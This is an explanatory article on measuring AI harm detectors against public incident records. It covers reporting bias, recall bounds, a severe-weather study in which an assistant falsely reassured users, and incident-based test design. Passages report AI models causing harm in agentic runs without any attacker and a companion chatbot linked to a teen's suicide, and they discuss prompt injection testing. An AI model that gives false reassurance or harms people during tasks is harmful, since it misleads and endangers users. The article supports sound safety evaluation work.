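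Suppose a detector catches 90% of the sexual harms and 40% of the psychological ones. Its recall on these two groups of records would be 66%. If psychological harms were half as likely as sexual harms to enter a database, true recall would be 58%, and if they were a tenth as likely, 45%. The detection rates and reporting ratios are invented, because the study did not test a detector or estimate how many harms were missing.

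One of its cases, in which a fourteen-year-old boy used a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide, shows a limitation that better reporting alone would not remove. Jiao and colleagues note that a relationship like this can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. A filter that checks each reply separately could miss the danger, and a tester who replayed only the last conversation would not test the pattern across conversations.

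They attributed only 196 of the 1,331 incidents mainly to a technical failure of the model. Most of the others involved misuse or the way someone deployed the system. This supports their argument that tests of model outputs are insufficient, but the labels are uncertain. Two people labelled the incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

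The dataset does not record each incident's country or reporting channel. A tester would have to return to the sources to check whether a detector scores differently on court cases than on press stories, or across countries.

### Official alerts as ground truth

A tester can sometimes avoid relying on public reports by choosing an event that an institution records as it happens. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant tells people that conditions are calm while an official weather alert is active. The event is the alert, which the National Weather Service issues whether or not anyone later reports damage.

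He polled the agency's public feed during four days in October 2026 and saved the alerts, because that feed shows only active ones. He then replayed 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only some versions of the assistant could see the alerts.

The data had gaps even though it came from an official source. Fadurudeen's computer was asleep for 77% of the collection period, so he lost every alert that began and ended while it slept. If it had alternated between ten hours asleep and three hours awake, it would have recorded 92% of nine-hour alerts but only 29% of 45-minute alerts. The actual gaps were probably less regular, but they also made short alerts more likely to be missed. Fadurudeen notes that short flash flood and tornado warnings are the most likely to be missing. The final set contains no alert of the highest severity.

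An earlier version also included ten false records, which were tsunami warnings that the agency had sent to test its system. Fadurudeen noticed only when he read a reply in which the model identified one of them as a test.

The largest error came from his first method of labeling the assistant's answers, an automatic text check for wording that suggested false reassurance. He later read all 342 answers to the alert cases and found 57 that falsely reassured the user, 53 of which the text check had missed. The table compares two versions of the assistant that could not see the alerts, one of which was instructed to admit this.

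| | No instruction | Told to admit that it could not see alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 69 | 69 |
| False reassurance according to the text check | 15 (22%) | 4 (6%) |
| False reassurance according to a human reader | 26 (38%) | 31 (45%) |
| Found by both | 3 | 1 |

The instruction removed almost three quarters of the errors according to the text check, but the human reader found no improvement, only a small increase that could easily be due to chance. The faulty detector changed the verdict on a safeguard, although the alerts used as ground truth were the same for both versions.

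The human labels have weaknesses too. Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, was the only reader. He wrote the final labelling rules after seeing some results, and these rules reduced his finished product's error count from 6 in 66 answers to none. Under the final rules, no version that could see the alerts gave false reassurance, and a few disputed labels would not reverse so large a difference from 26 in 69.

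The number of false alarms also depended on how an alarm was defined. One version with access to the alerts warned of at least a minor danger in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert. If only warnings of moderate or more serious danger count as alarms, the number falls to one.

### Scoring a detector with incident records

These tests suggest reporting recall separately for each reporting channel. A buyer would then see that a perfect injection detector catches 85% of researchers' demonstrations but 3% of known harms in actual use, a difference that a pooled score hides. If the channels contain too few cases for separate scores, the tester can at least publish how many cases came from each.

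The tester should also publish the selection rules and the number of cases each rule removed. RealHarm's rules are clear, but the paper does not report how many of the 700 incidents were excluded because the text was missing and how many because they involved a different kind of system. The number excluded for missing text would help readers judge how much the selection depends on the wording being public. The rules should also cover duplicates, corrections to records and any change in labels after the tester has seen results.

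None of this reveals harms that the detector missed and that left no public record. A company that runs a detector can estimate how many it missed by reviewing a random sample of the conversations the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector checks a million conversations and flags 2,000, of which reviewers judge 1,200 harmful. The reviewers then read a random 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find three harmful ones. This suggests that the detector missed about 600 harmful conversations and has a recall of about 67%.

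The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three cases, and a 95% interval for recall would run from about 41% to 91%. If reviewers read 50,000 conversations and found 30 harms, the interval would narrow to between 58% and 75%. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations that a different, more sensitive detector rates as risky, then weighting the results to correct for this. Ideally, the reviewers would not know which conversations the filter flagged. For harms that develop over months, they would have to sample users' histories instead of single conversations.

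Outside testers rarely have access to such data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with companies to obtain their audit data and logs of near misses, instead of relying only on public databases. It also suggests calculating bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Applied to recall, where m is measured recall and u is the share of harms without a record, true recall must lie between:

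m × (1 − u) and m × (1 − u) + u

If 90% of harms have no record, a detector with a measured recall of 76% could have a true recall anywhere from 8% to 98%. This range is too wide to help anyone choose a detector.

A tester can narrow them by assuming a limit on how uneven reporting is. Let k be how many times as likely a flagged harm is to have a record as a missed one. Then:

true ratio of flagged to missed harms = measured ratio / k

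LLMGuard flagged 52 of RealHarm's unsafe conversations and missed 16. If k is between 0.5 and 2, its true recall is between 62% and 87%, before allowing for sampling error. If a buyer requires at least 70% recall, LLMGuard appears to pass with 76%, but it fails if k is above 1.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which flagged 60 and missed 8, fails only if k is above 3.2.

To compare two detectors, the tester needs only the cases that exactly one of them flagged. Suppose Lakera alone caught 15 of RealHarm's cases and Azure alone caught 10, which would fit their totals of 38 and 33. Azure would have the higher true recall if the kind of case that only Lakera catches were more than 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as the kind that only Azure catches. Publishing results for each case would let others make this calculation, which they cannot do from the totals alone.

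Someone still has to decide which values of k are plausible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) proposes panels of specialists, such as experts on self-driving cars, who combine incident data with their own knowledge to judge how a type of incident is developing. A similar panel could suggest a range for k, which the tester should label as a judgement.

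### Failures that designers did not imagine

Supporters of incident-based tests can reply that finding an overlooked kind of failure may be worth more than an accurate recall figure. Sidhu and colleagues cite research that used incident databases to find gaps between the risks developers assumed and their systems' actual effects. Kumar and colleagues look for gaps in existing tests and also use incidents as starting points for new ones.

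ROGUE-AI provides good evidence for this reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs in which an attacker tried to influence it with untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of runs without an attacker. A developer who had tested it only for prompt injection would have missed a serious weakness. This conclusion doesn't depend on how complete the catalogue is.

Incidents do not always reveal new kinds of failure. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, searched the AIID and AIAAIC for risks to children that expert guidelines had overlooked. Of about 250 incidents found by keyword, 90 were relevant, and most of those fitted categories the experts had already listed. Kong suggests this is because reported incidents often describe extreme harms. But categories such as "mental health" and "privacy" are broad, so an incident could fit one and still involve a failure that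 nobody had tested.

The study also shows that a test built from incidents can be narrow. Kong chose 13 education incidents and had a language model write five harmful requests for each. More than half of the 65 requests concerned cheating. Three versions of Llama Guard, a content filter, caught only 48% to 51% of the 65. That is a gap if a school wants the filter to stop cheating, but it is little evidence of how well the filter catches other dangers to children. The 65 requests are also less informative than requests from 65 separate incidents would be, because the five written for each incident are similar.

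Le Jeune and colleagues recommend combining incidents with tests that start from general principles, because such tests can include harms that companies have kept private or that have not yet happened. For a companion chatbot, such a test might simulate a relationship lasting several months, even if no database contains the full conversation.
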